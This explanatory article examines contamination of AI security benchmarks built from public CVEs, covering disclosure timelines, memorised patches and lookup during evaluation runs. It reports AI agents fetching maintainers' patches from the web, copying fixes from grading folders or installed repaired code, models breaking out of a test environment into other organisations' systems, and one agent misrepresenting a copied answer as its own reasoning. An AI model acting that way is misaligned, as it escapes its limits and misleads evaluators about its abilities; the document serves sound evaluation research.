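# Contamination of security benchmarks built from published vulnerabilities

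## How published vulnerabilities become AI security tests

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a program's security, for instance by reading data without permission or running their own code on someone else's computer. AI companies and outside researchers now measure how well AI models can find, exploit and fix such flaws. Many of these tests, or benchmarks, reuse vulnerabilities already found, fixed and described in public. Language models learn from text and code collected from the internet, so a model may have been trained on information about a flaw before being tested on it. Researchers call it contamination when a model has been exposed to information about a test's answers that lets it score without using the skill being tested.

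Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *CyberGym* that the developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models report results on the benchmark in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Readers of these cards want to know what a model could do to software that nobody has examined yet. Whether a score on old vulnerabilities is good evidence of this depends on what was already public about them, and therefore on how a vulnerability's public record is created.

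### From a faulty commit to a public record

Programmers usually keep a project's source code in a repository that stores each change as a separate commit. A vulnerability enters with one of these commits, mostly by mistake, and can stay for a long time. Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days before automated tools expose a flaw, even in projects under constant testing. A user, a hired auditor, a security researcher or a program may find the flaw. Fuzzers, a common kind of program for this, feed large numbers of random inputs to the software and detect crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on popular open-source projects and has uncovered more than 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016. A flaw is called a zero-day if neither the software's maintainers nor the public know about it when it is discovered.

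The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes what should happen next. The finder reports the flaw privately, by email or through a reporting form on a code-hosting site such as GitHub. The report may include a proof of concept, which is an input that shows the vulnerability exists by triggering it. Crashing the program is enough. An exploit is an input or program that uses the vulnerability to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running code. The finder and maintainers then agree on an embargo, a period of secrecy in which the maintainers write a fix. The longest default embargo among the groups the guide lists is 90 days. The coordination centre CERT/CC publishes after 45 days even if no fix exists, with a few exceptions.

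The repair is a commit, called the fix commit, and the lines it changes are the patch diff. In an open-source project, anyone can read both once the maintainers add them to the public repository. On the day of the release, the maintainers also publish an advisory, a notice that describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. They post it on the project's security page, in the release notes or to a mailing list. OpenSSF sees little point in withholding details for more than a few days, because attackers can usually work out an attack from the code change alone. Once a flaw is disclosed or patched, it is called an N-day, or a "one-day" in many papers.

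The CVE catalogue is the public list of known software vulnerabilities. Each entry, itself called a CVE, has an identifier such as CVE-2024-1086. The CVE Program authorises several kinds of organisation to assign identifiers and write entries, including software suppliers, open-source foundations, research groups and national response teams. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), these organisations must publish an entry within 72 hours of disclosing its identifier, and should do so within 24. The entry must name an affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw where the writer knows it, and point to at least one other public source. Many researchers collect these entries, along with severity scores on a scale up to ten, from the National Vulnerability Database, which the US government maintains.

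Exploit write-ups follow no common schedule. Finders often post a technical account on their own or their employer's website on the day of the patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, waits longer. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a vendor ships a patch 47 days after the report, the team publishes the details on day 77. For flaws that Google's fuzzers find, OSS-Fuzz's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines* set publication at 90 days after the report or at the release of the fix, whichever comes first.

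A single vulnerability has several publication dates, which can be far apart. Giovanni Gatti Pinheiro (2026), in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, notes that a fix commit may predate the CVE entry by months or years. This complicates any comparison with a model's knowledge cutoff, the date a developer gives for the end of the model's training data. The same flaw can have a pre-cutoff fix (published before that date) and a post-cutoff CVE entry (published after it).

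### Finding and reproducing a flaw

Benchmark builders have used these records to create four kinds of task: finding a flaw, reproducing it, exploiting it and patching it. The system being tested is usually an agent, a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and try again after a failure.

In a finding task, the agent gets source code and no hints. *HoF-Bench* (2026) uses 95 public CVEs from eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. The company AISLE credits its own AI systems with finding all 95. For each project, the benchmark uses one snapshot of the code that still contains all the selected flaws, so a tool has only eight codebases to scan, and the published entries list the flaws it should find. A report that matches nothing on such a list is hard to score because it may be a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody has recorded.

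Reproduction tests avoid that difficulty by giving the agent the code and a description of a known flaw, then requiring a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. The main example, CyberGym, contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. All of them come from OSS-Fuzz. CyberGym took 1,368 from ARVO, a collection that packages OSS-Fuzz findings so that others can rerun them. Its builders gathered the other 139, which are newer, partly to compare results before and after models' knowledge cutoffs. Nearly all the flaws are memory errors in C or C++ programs, where the software reads or writes memory it should not touch.

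The construction relies on OSS-Fuzz, which keeps the input that first crashed a program and retests it as the project changes. When the input stops causing a crash, the fix must be among the last day's commits. Wang and colleagues used binary search to find the first of those commits on which the input no longer crashed the program. The task includes the code just before and just after this fix, the patch diff, and the OSS-Fuzz input as a reference answer. They had the language model GPT-4.1 write the description by rephrasing the fix's commit message. They excluded vulnerabilities whose messages were too vague or covered several fixes, and a human check of 300 cases found that this filter had 96% precision.

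The resulting descriptions are short, with a median of 24 words, while the median codebase has 387,491 lines. They can still be specific. In one successful run shown in the paper, the description named the faulty function and the condition that triggers the bug. The agent searched the source code for those names, found a sample file of the right format in the project, and altered it until the program crashed.

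Grading is automatic. The builders compile each program with sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program with an error report when it misuses memory. The agent may test its inputs against the pre-patch version and refine them. To score, an input must crash the pre-patch version but not the post-patch version. The second condition matters because large programs contain many bugs, and an input that crashes both versions has probably triggered a different one, though some such inputs did reveal zero-days. The two versions normally differ by a single commit, so an input that crashes only the earlier one must depend on something the fix changed. In 18 cases, the agents' inputs showed that the historical patch was incomplete, so the builders replaced the post-patch version with a later one that fully fixed the bug.

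This is a strict test of whether the input works, but it doesn't measure how the agent produced it. An agent that recalls the input from training gets the same score as one that derives it from the source code.

CyberGym also has four difficulty levels. At level 0 the agent gets only the code and has to find a vulnerability itself. Level 1, the standard setting, adds the description. Level 2 adds a crash trace showing which functions were running when the reference input caused the crash, and level 3 adds the patch diff and the repaired code. GPT-4.1's success rate was 3.5% at level 0 and rose at each higher level. At level 1, the best result on the full set in the 2025 paper was 17.9%, for Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reached 22.0% on a random subset of 300.

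### Exploiting and patching

In an exploitation task, the agent must cause a defined kind of damage. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 CVEs in open-source web applications, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and rated critical (a severity score of at least 9.0). Each vulnerable application runs in an isolated environment, and the agent is told to achieve any one of eight goals, such as making the site unresponsive, reading a secret database table or logging in as administrator without permission. A grading program beside the application checks for each effect, for example by testing whether the contents of a database table have changed. The agent does not receive the application's source code, according to *BountyBench* (2025).

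The prompts come in two versions whose names can mislead. The "one-day" version gives the agent the flaw's description from the National Vulnerability Database, which the "zero-day" version leaves out. Every flaw in the set was public, so the "zero-day" version imitates a zero-day by withholding a description that the model may have seen in training. Wang and colleagues use "one-day" differently, for the level of CyberGym at which the agent sees the patch.

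Because any of the eight goals counts, an agent can also succeed by exploiting a flaw other than the one in the CVE entry. Zhu and colleagues describe a payroll application in which one agent broke in through a different flaw that was easier to find. Their paper reports the scores inconsistently. The abstract gives the best result as 13%, while the results section gives 13% without the description and 25% with it. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published results on the benchmark, lists 10% and 12.5%, in line with the abstract. It also reports that a later audit found faults in the original evaluation design and that version 2.0 corrected them. OpenAI's February 2026 figure of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex comes from the uncorrected first version and covers 34 of the 40 tasks.

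At least two other benchmarks share the name CVE-Bench, and both test patching. Wang, Liu and Xiao's *CVE-Bench* (2025) has 509 CVEs from 120 popular repositories in Python, Java, JavaScript and PHP. The agent gets the code as it stood just before the fix, with one of three levels of help: the CVE description alone, the description and the faulty file, or both of these and the faulty function. An agent running GPT-4 repaired about 14% of the Python flaws with the least help and 21% with the most. Gatti Pinheiro's CVE-Bench has 20 Python CVEs, mostly disclosed after March 2026, and the best of five models succeeded in half of its runs.

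A patch is harder to grade than a crash because a repair can take many forms, and it may leave the vulnerability open or close it by breaking something users need. Wang, Liu and Xiao wrote a test for each CVE that follows the path of the known attack. Gatti Pinheiro keeps a security test hidden from the agent until the end and also runs the project's existing tests, so a patch that breaks old functions fails. Five of these security tests initially rejected valid repairs that differed from the maintainers', and correcting them raised the models' scores by three to seven percentage points.

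*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) combines the tasks into a sequence and covers 920 vulnerabilities. The agent must find a flaw, prove it with an input that triggers it, and then write a patch that passes the developers' own tests. Agents did well at patching but much worse at finding and proving flaws.

### Why builders rely on public records

Building these tests is slow even when the vulnerability is already known. Zhu and colleagues needed between 5 and 24 hours of human work to set up each application and reproduce its exploit, and they used published proofs of concept where these existed. A public record confirms that the flaw is real and helps locate the fix. GitHub's advisory database links CVEs to their fix commits, and Gatti Pinheiro calls that link the detail that makes this kind of benchmark possible. With a fixed version for comparison, a program can grade thousands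 of attempts without a human judge. Old flaws are also safer to distribute. CyberGym includes only vulnerabilities that had been patched for at least three months.

Building these tests depends on publication, which is also how the answers reach training data. The CVE rules forbid an entry from being the first and only disclosure of a flaw, so every flaw with a properly published CVE is described in at least two public documents. The CVE Program also recommends that the supporting source be readable without a login, and suggests depositing copies with services such as the Internet Archive. This makes the material easy for web crawlers to collect. CyberGym's data all comes from public repositories, and the description in each prompt paraphrases a message in the project's own history. The CyberGym paper acknowledges that training data may include both the code and the reports. One description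 that Wang, Liu and Xiao print, for a flaw in the server tool ajenti, contains the identifier of the fix commit, which would help an agent that can look it up online or remembers it from training.

Benchmarks can add to the public material about vulnerabilities. *CWE-bench* (2026) released its 100 public tasks with their reference patches and the records of 4,400 attempts by AI agents, including the agents' final patches.

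High scores on tests built from published vulnerabilities are hard to interpret. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of automatically collected CVEs with working proofs of concept and validated patches. *PatchBench* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench's 300 patching tasks, and the model passed 97.3% of them. The paper gives two reasons to doubt this score. The agent may have reproduced the developers' patches from memory, or it may have stopped the one crash that the grader checks without repairing the underlying flaw. Better tests can deal with the second possibility, but a memorised copy of the correct patch would still pass them.

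## What each published record gives away

How much a public record can raise a model's score depends on which record the model has seen and what the grader checks. A model that remembers a patch can complete the patching task, but it would need to do more work to exploit the same flaw.

### Records and tasks

Besides the CVE text, advisory, patch diff, proof of concept and exploit write-up, many fixes come with a regression test, a small program that maintainers run after later changes to check that the flaw has not come back. The test often contains an input that triggers the flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of exploitation tasks, uses such inputs for flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers. It takes them from the tests that V8's developers published with each patch, because the crashing inputs from Google's fuzzer are private.

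The table shows what a model would know if it accurately remembered a typical record of each kind. Individual records vary a good deal.

| Record | Finding the flaw | Reproducing it | Exploiting it | Patching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE text | Product, affected versions and type of flaw, sometimes the function | The kind of input that causes trouble | What an attacker could gain | The kind of mistake to correct |
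| Advisory | Much the same, often with a link to the fix commit | Settings or features the flaw depends on | The access an attacker needs first | The fixed version, often with a link to the fix commit |
| Patch diff | The exact file and lines | The condition the input has to meet, but not the input | The cause of the flaw, but no attack | The complete answer |
| Regression test | The feature or function at fault | Often the complete answer | A starting point | How the repaired program should behave |
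| Proof of concept | The faulty code, if the agent runs the input and traces the crash | The complete answer | A starting point | A way to check a repair |
| Exploit write-up | Usually the location and cause | Usually enough to build the input | The complete answer, or most of it | The cause, and sometimes the fix |

Remembering a published record helps a model only if the record adds to what the prompt contains. CyberGym's standard setting gives the agent a description of the flaw, so remembering the CVE text helps little, but remembering the proof of concept would solve the task. ExploitGym gives the agent both a description and a triggering input, so only knowledge of the patch or of an actual exploit would give a model an advantage.

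Some records are also easier for a model to memorize than others. The median patch in CyberGym changes seven lines in one file, and the median reference input is 259 bytes long. Patches are readable text, and copies of them appear in repositories, advisories and blog posts. Many of the inputs are binary files, which are probably less common in training data made up mainly of text and code. CVE entries often lack a working proof of concept. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from public reports, and much longer without a usable proof of concept.

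The grading method can also favor memorized patches. Vals AI's *CyberBench* runs each submitted patch on hidden inputs and compares the results with those of the maintainers' repaired version. A copy of the maintainers' patch recalled from memory would necessarily match, while a repair the model devised itself might not if it handles an unusual input differently.

### A worked example: CVE-2018-1002201

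This flaw affected zt-zip, a Java library for handling zip archives. Versions before 1.13 did not properly check the file names in an archive before unpacking it. A name containing "../", which refers to the folder above, could make the library write a file outside the destination folder. Programmers call this path traversal. The security company Snyk found the same mistake in many projects in 2018 and named it Zip Slip.

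Snyk privately warned maintainers about Zip Slip and gave them 60 days before announcing it publicly on 5 June 2018. Snyk's *Behind the disclosure* (2018) acknowledges that the affected projects were open source, so anyone could see the fixes in their repositories during that time. Snyk's list of affected software, *Zip Slip vulnerability*, dates the zt-zip fix to 26 April, 40 days before the announcement. Snyk also published a technical paper on this type of flaw, along with examples of vulnerable code and suggested fixes.

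The official catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2018-1002201* (2018), followed on 25 July and links to the fix commit. Snyk had assigned the number on 17 May. GitHub's advisory database added a notice on 13 May 2022, according to Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2018-1002201* (2022). A researcher would date the flaw 90 days late by using the CVE entry and four years late by using the GitHub advisory.

The fix commit contains the whole answer to a finding task. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, included this flaw in a test of five models. They gave each model the source files changed by the maintainers' fix and asked which methods (Java's term for functions) needed modification. The answer key is the list of methods the maintainers modified, in this case only "process". OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives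 the same file and function name in its entry *CVE-2018-1002201* (2018), so a reader can find them without opening the commit.

Dozono and colleagues point out that programmers can often fix a flaw in more than one place, but their scoring accepts only the place the maintainers chose. A model that remembers the fix therefore has an advantage over one that analyses the code correctly but proposes a different valid repair. The answer key may also be incomplete. OSV lists three changed functions named "process", and Miggo's *CVE-2018-1002201*, a security company's page on the flaw, also describes changes at three points in the file. If the key contains only one of the three, a model that correctly names them all would lose marks for false alarms.

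For the reproduction task, an agent needs an archive containing a file with the kind of name the CVE text describes, and Snyk keeps sample archives for testing in a public repository. Few flaws are this easy to reproduce from a description. To trigger a typical memory error, an agent has to build a file that is valid enough for the program to accept but wrong in exactly one respect.

The maintainers fixed the library by making it work out where each file would end up and reject suspicious names that led outside the destination folder. That check has been public since the fix commit. Dozono and colleagues also print the repaired method in their paper, with comments marking where the fix begins and ends, so training on the paper exposes a model to another copy of the answer.

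### What the information is worth in a prompt

Researchers cannot easily observe what a model remembers, but they can put the same information in its prompt and measure the difference. CyberGym does roughly this with four levels of information. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws when given only the source code, 9.4% when also given a description of the flaw, 13.1% when the crash trace was added, and 17.1% when the patch diff and repaired code were added as well.

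The short description nearly tripled the success rate, and all the information together raised it almost fivefold. Yet even with the patch, which showed the faulty lines, GPT-4.1 failed to build an input that reached them in more than four-fifths of the tasks.

Newer models are far better at that part. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026 with the description alone, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%. Adding the patch to the prompt could raise Mythos Preview's score by at most 17 points. That limit doesn't show how much of the 83.1% came from patches or inputs the model had seen in training.

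The levels are a rough guide to the value of memory, and they can mislead in both directions. The patch in the prompt is complete, correct and clearly relevant. A model working from memory first has to recognise the code as something it has read about. It may then recall a garbled version of the fix, the repair of a neighbouring bug, or only a vague association between a function and a past problem. The measured gains therefore probably overstate the value of remembering the same records.

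However, no level includes the reference input, which would solve the task. A model that had memorised it could do far better than 17.1%. Memorisation is most plausible for short inputs, but these also belong to the easiest tasks, so either skill or memory could explain a higher success rate on them. Given the description, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 43.5% of tasks whose reference input was under ten bytes, but on fewer than 8% of those with inputs over 100 bytes.

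Because each level keeps everything from the one before, the experiment cannot show how much a patch would help an agent that has no description. GPT-4.1 could also use whatever it remembered at every level, including the one with code alone. Memory does not seem to have helped it much at that level. Of the 142 flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff, it reproduced five from the code alone, which is also 3.5%. Five successes are too few to rule out a modest effect.

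### Five types of contamination

A model can benefit from published answers without memorising a particular patch. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five types of contamination and arranges them by the precaution each one gets past.

Direct contamination means the test item itself was in the training data, whether word for word, translated or partly paraphrased. CyberGym's data is free to download, so developers could train a later model on its task descriptions, perhaps without noticing. Keeping a test private prevents this kind of contamination.

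Derivative contamination occurs when a model has seen the source material for a test item. Even if a tester wrote a new question about zt-zip today and kept it private, a model could still answer it from the 2018 records. Angulo and colleagues say this problem is endemic in cybersecurity, law and clinical genomics, because experts in these fields have to document the facts publicly before anyone can build a test on them. They suggest controlling where the source material comes from, or writing items that require a model to combine several sources.

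Temporal contamination occurs when a model's training data covers an event that happened after a test question was written and reveals its answer. Suppose a test presents newly published CVE entries and asks which of the flaws attackers will exploit within a year. The entries do not contain the answer, but the training data of a model built two years later may include reports of the attacks. A fair version would use only flaws whose outcome was still unknown at the model's knowledge cutoff.

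Distributional contamination is harder to identify. It occurs when a test item is new but its pattern is so common in the training data that the model can skip the reasoning the test is meant to require. Zip Slip, a vulnerability in code that unpacks archives, is a good candidate. Snyk found the same vulnerable code in many Java projects and in almost all the Stack Overflow answers it checked. A model could learn to flag any code that unpacks archives, and so get the right answer even on a private program written last week.

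Whether this is a fault depends on how the score is used. A company that wants a tool to catch common mistakes might be happy with such a score, but it would be poor evidence that the model can find unfamiliar flaws. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing in advance a set of changes that leave the problem intact, such as renaming variables, and reporting scores with and without them. A gap larger than chance would explain would be evidence of distributional contamination, though not proof.

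Acquired contamination happens during the test and includes what security researchers would call lookup. The test environment may contain the answer. Dozono and colleagues' dataset, for example, includes each project's full version history. The models they tested saw only the text of selected files, but an agent with access to the repository could search the history for the fix commit. An agent with internet access may find the advisory or the benchmark itself.

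In rare cases an agent may break out of its isolated environment. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test broke out and got into other organisations' systems. Accounts conflict on whether the break-in gave them an answer key. Lookup depends on the tools and access in each run, so a benchmark's builders cannot rule it out for everyone who uses the test. Each tester has to secure the environment and read the transcripts. Angulo and colleagues checked 41 documents on AI evaluations and found none that addressed all five types.

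Keeping the test set private prevents only direct contamination. If a company builds a private test from fifty old CVEs and writes new descriptions for all of them, the answer key still consists of faulty functions, crashing inputs and patches that other people published years earlier. A model trained on the open internet could have had that material in its training data. Secrecy protects what the staff add: the wording, the selection of flaws, and any new inputs or exploits. If no exploit for a flaw has ever been public, the entire answer could be a new one that the staff write and keep private.

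### Tasks without a published solution

ExploitGym contains tasks with and without a published exploit. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 the V8 engine and 193 the Linux kernel. The agent has to turn an input that triggers the vulnerability into an exploit that runs code without permission. It proves success by retrieving a secret value it could not otherwise read. The default setting hides the patch.

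The kernel tasks come from two sources. Google's kernelCTF programme collects working exploits and publishes them with detailed write-ups. Wang, Schiller and colleagues reduced each exploit to an input that only triggers the flaw and removed the exploitation details from the description. This keeps the solution out of the prompt, but the originals are still online, where anyone can collect them as training data. The other source, Google's kernel-fuzzing service syzbot, provides a short program that triggers each flaw but does not provide an exploit. Most of the ordinary-program tasks also began as fuzzer findings and came through CyberGym. Many of these flaws may never have been exploited, and some may be impossible to exploit.

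Wang, Schiller and colleagues list the lack of reference exploits as a limitation because they cannot tell an impossible task from a hard one. They also say contamination is less of a concern because complete solutions are not widely available. This seems right for complete solutions, and their results allow a rough estimate of the exposure. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, including 12 in the kernel, while GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120, including 22 in the kernel. If both models had copied all their kernel exploits from kernelCTF, copying would account for 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's successes and 18% of GPT-5.5's. The true limit could be somewhat higher because some browser and ordinary-program flaws may also have public exploits.

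More direct evidence comes from a browser task in which GPT-5.4 turned a crash first reported in October 2025, after its knowledge cutoff, into an exploit that ran code. The original input crashed only a debug build of V8, so the published material was far from a working exploit. The testers had switched off several standard protections, and the exploit failed once they restored them.

The argument is weaker for partial answers, because a model may have read the patch or a discussion of the cause even if nobody published an exploit. Agents did better on V8 flaws that people had reported than on those a fuzzer had found. Wang, Schiller and colleagues attribute this to the greater severity of flaws that people report. But they also note that public issue trackers contain discussions relevant to exploitation, and reports written by people are more likely to attract them. The comparison cannot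 separate the effect of severity from the effect of having read such discussions.

Old software usually contains several published flaws, so an agent might ignore the assigned one and use another that it remembers. To catch this, ExploitGym has a second AI agent read the transcript and reject any exploit that relies on a different flaw or reproduces a known public exploit. This judge rejected 69 of Claude Mythos Preview's 226 successful break-ins and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues inspected such cases by hand, they mostly saw agents come across a more useful flaw while studying the assigned one, which looks more like discovery than recall.

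Two of the researchers checked the judges on 58 successful transcripts by deciding independently whether each exploit used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5's verdicts matched theirs in all 58 cases and Claude Opus 4.6's in 56. This is good evidence that the judges can identify the flaw, but it does not test the rule against copying, since an exploit copied from a kernelCTF write-up would also use the intended flaw. The judge receives the task materials, the transcript and the agent's files, but not the public exploit. Unless it recognizes that exploit from its training, it can detect copying only if the transcript shows signs that the agent was working from memory.

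## Evidence that models recall or look up known answers

A correct patch or exploit does not show how the agent arrived at it, so researchers have to infer this from details in the answer or from the transcript, which records what the agent wrote and the commands it ran. A tester can prevent lookup by cutting off web access and deleting files that contain the answer, but cannot delete what a model remembers from its training.

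### Signs of recall in a single answer

The most convincing evidence is a match with the known answer in a detail that the task did not require and the agent could not have worked out from the code. Many programmers would add the same missing length check, but very few would explain it in the same long comment or make the same typo.

*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes the security company Endor Labs' audit of AI-written code. The strongest signs of recall were long comments copied from the real fix, unusual phrasing, occasional typos, exact names of configuration settings, and CVE identifiers that appeared in the real fix but not in the prompt. A model cannot work out a CVE identifier by reasoning about the code, although an agent might find one in a changelog or another project file.

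One of Compagna's examples comes from Plone, a content management system. The real fix let site owners control which types of uploaded file a browser may display and which it must download. The agent's patch matched this fix in details that were not in the task description. It imported the same security functions, used the same logic for allowed and forbidden types, and repeated the real fix's comments, including "You can control which mimetypes may be shown inline".

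A model leaves no such signs if it remembers a fix but writes its own comments, or if it remembers only which function was at fault, even though that is most of the answer when the task is to find the vulnerability. A match on a short fix is also weak evidence of recall, because two people who understand the same bug may well write the same condition in the same place.

In *PatchBench*, an agent fixing a flaw in OpenEXR, an image library, added the same boundary check as the maintainers, at the same point and with the same return value. Its error message was slightly different, and it also changed the limit of a loop, which the maintainers had not done. The paper treats the match as a possible sign of contamination, but the check could equally be the obvious repair.

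### The Endor Labs audit

Endor Labs runs a public leaderboard that tests AI agents on SusVibes, a benchmark built from past vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The agent has to write code that works and does not contain the vulnerability. Function and security are tested and scored separately, and the security score is usually far lower. The top entry, GPT-5.5 running in the coding tool Cursor, scores 84.9% on function and 24.0% on security.

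The prompt tells agents to rely on their own reasoning and forbids searching the version history or the web for a fix, as well as "any other method of recovering an existing fix". Compagna therefore counts recall as cheating, while granting that human developers also use what they have seen before. An agent can obey a ban on web searches, but it is much less clear that a model can tell a fix it remembers from one it has worked out.

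In June 2026, after suspiciously good results, the company extended its checks to cover recall and leftover copies of repaired code, and applied them to most of the leaderboard. It confirmed 182 cases of cheating and attributed 137 (75%) to recall. In six cases, the agent read a repaired copy of the code in its workspace. The other 39 involved version history or the web, and 35 of those came from two entries, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code.

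The post reports no error rate for these judgments. Some of the 137 may be cases of convergence, and the audit probably missed recalled fixes that lacked telltale details.

The scores for Claude Opus 4.8 fell noticeably after the audit:

| Agent program | Functional score before | Functional score after | Security score before | Security score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.7% | 73.7% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
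| Cursor | 84.9% | 75.4% | 24.7% | 20.7% |

Recall does not account for the whole change, because Endor Labs corrected its test grading at the same time. The old method counted how many tests failed without checking which ones. In a task from the image library Pillow, it allowed up to three failures, so it passed the agent's code with two, even though one of them was the security test. The correction could also raise an agent's score. GPT-5.4's security score rose by 4.5 points after the re-evaluation.

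Compagna says cheating changed the leaderboard more than the new grading did, but does not separate the two effects for each model. The number of tasks also seems to have changed. All the earlier scores for Claude Opus 4.8 correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 166, and all the later ones to whole numbers out of 179. The nine-point fall in the model's security score with Claude Code is therefore a poor estimate of how much recall had added to the score.

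Endor Labs sells security products, so it benefits from evidence that AI agents write insecure code. Its examples are still useful because anyone can compare them with the public fixes. No independent group appears to have repeated the audit on SusVibes.

### Copying or convergence

The closest independent evidence comes from PatchBench, which compared AI-written patches with the maintainers' own on SEC-bench. Its similarity score compares the changed lines and the logic around them, ignoring comments and the wording of messages. Depending on the model, 22% to 28% of the agents' patches closely matched the maintainers'. When the same models saw only the faulty code and had no tools, the share was 8% to 13%.

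*PatchBench* labels the close matches as memorised, but it validated the score against human judgments of whether two patches were similar, not why. It suggests that agents see more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the fix. But an agent that can read the whole project and test its repair is also better able to work out the right fix, which will often be the one the maintainers chose.

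The share of close matches fell to between 0% and 1.4% on PatchBench's own tasks, which use altered versions of old flaws. Copying would explain this drop, but the choice of flaws would have made matches rarer even without any recall. PatchBench selected flaws whose cause lies away from the point where the program crashes, and about 40% of the agents' patches changed a different place from the reference repair.

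There is also evidence against wholesale copying. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) tested models on 112 historical bugs, using the tests maintainers had added with each fix. Patches by Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the known crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only 60.7%. An exact copy of the real fix would have passed both. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash were therefore not exact copies, though the model may have partly recalled the real fix for some of them. The result does not establish how the model produced the patches that passed the maintainers' tests.

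A model may also have memorised code without using it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave models the first 40% of each block of changed code from real projects and asked them to continue. Claude Fable 5 reproduced 15.1% of the benchmark's blocks almost word for word. Yet no model that had memorised ten or more projects did measurably better on those projects than on the others. Claude Opus 5.5 could recite 27 blocks exactly, but when it had to write the same code as part of a task, its solutions contained on average only 20% of those blocks' lines.

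These were general programming tasks, and the result may not hold for vulnerability fixes, because advisories and blog posts repeat them so often. The result is also compatible with the Endor Labs audit, since a model can copy some answers without measurably raising its average score. Still, it means that a model's ability to recite a fix is weak evidence that its score depends on recall.

### The disclosure about CVE-2024-1086

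Recall of exploits is harder to study because fewer complete exploits are public. The clearest report is Anthropic's account of testing its own new model, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026). According to a footnote, the model was asked to exploit a set of known Linux kernel vulnerabilities, and in a few cases, such as CVE-2024-1086, it referred to walkthroughs that other people had published. The footnote does not give an exact count or indicate whether the model could have succeeded without them.

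The model probably recalled the walkthroughs rather than looking them up. Anthropic used containers without internet access when it searched for new flaws, and if it did the same for the kernel tests, the model could only have known the walkthroughs from its training.

Anthropic said it turned to unknown flaws (zero-days) largely because a model might recall known ones, but it still used known flaws to illustrate what its model could do. From a list of 100 kernel vulnerabilities recorded in 2024 and 2025, Claude Mythos Preview picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Carlini and colleagues concede that the model might have drawn on prior knowledge of these bugs, but they doubt it because the exploits were about as sophisticated as those it had written for zero-days.

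That comparison is a reason to think the model could have written such exploits unaided. It does not show that the model did so in any particular case, and the footnote shows that the model sometimes had help. Outsiders could also do little to check the comparison at the time, because most of the zero-day exploits were still secret.

### Lookup during the run

An agent that can run commands can look up a fix instead of remembering it. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, treats this as a separate problem from contaminated training data. In late 2025 it searched the logs of its own evaluations with an AI tool and had people check the successful cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, it found that GPT-5 got the answer from the web three times and OpenAI's o3 did so once. On 498 ordinary software bugs from the benchmark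 SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix.

These numbers are small, and CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases. Agents tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded in doing so. CAISI left internet access on during the SWE-bench runs so that agents could install the software they needed, but they could use the same installer to download the latest version of the library they were supposed to repair.

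Le and colleagues traced individual cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the agent's first four actions after reading the bug description were web requests, and the fourth fetched the maintainers' patch. In another, the agent read in the description that an older bug had returned, searched the version history, found the earlier repair and followed it almost line for line.

Le and colleagues point out that a human developer would have done the same in the second case. Version history from before the flaw is a legitimate source, since anyone repairing the program at the time would have had it. Later history gives the agent information that nobody had when the flaw was new.

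Models can also get answers from files left in the test environment. An early version of Le and colleagues' test setup let the agent read the grading folder, which contained the real patch, and in one case the agent's edits were identical to that patch. In the Endor Labs audit, one task came from Mako, a Python library for web page templates, and a repaired copy of Mako was already installed in the workspace. Claude Opus 4.8 opened that copy and reproduced the code character for character, including a comment citing an issue number.

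The model read the installed copy and, before reproducing it, immediately wrote that the copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently". According to Compagna, the transcript contains no earlier draft or idea that the copy could have confirmed. An agent's own account of how it reached an answer is not reliable evidence.

### Security puzzles

The largest measured effect of lookup comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program or decode a file to obtain a secret string called the flag. Players often publish their solutions afterwards. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested an existing agent, using three models, on 180 puzzles from contests held between 2017 and 2023. The agent solved 12.59% of the puzzles, and 24.07% when it had a web search tool and a prompt that encouraged its use.

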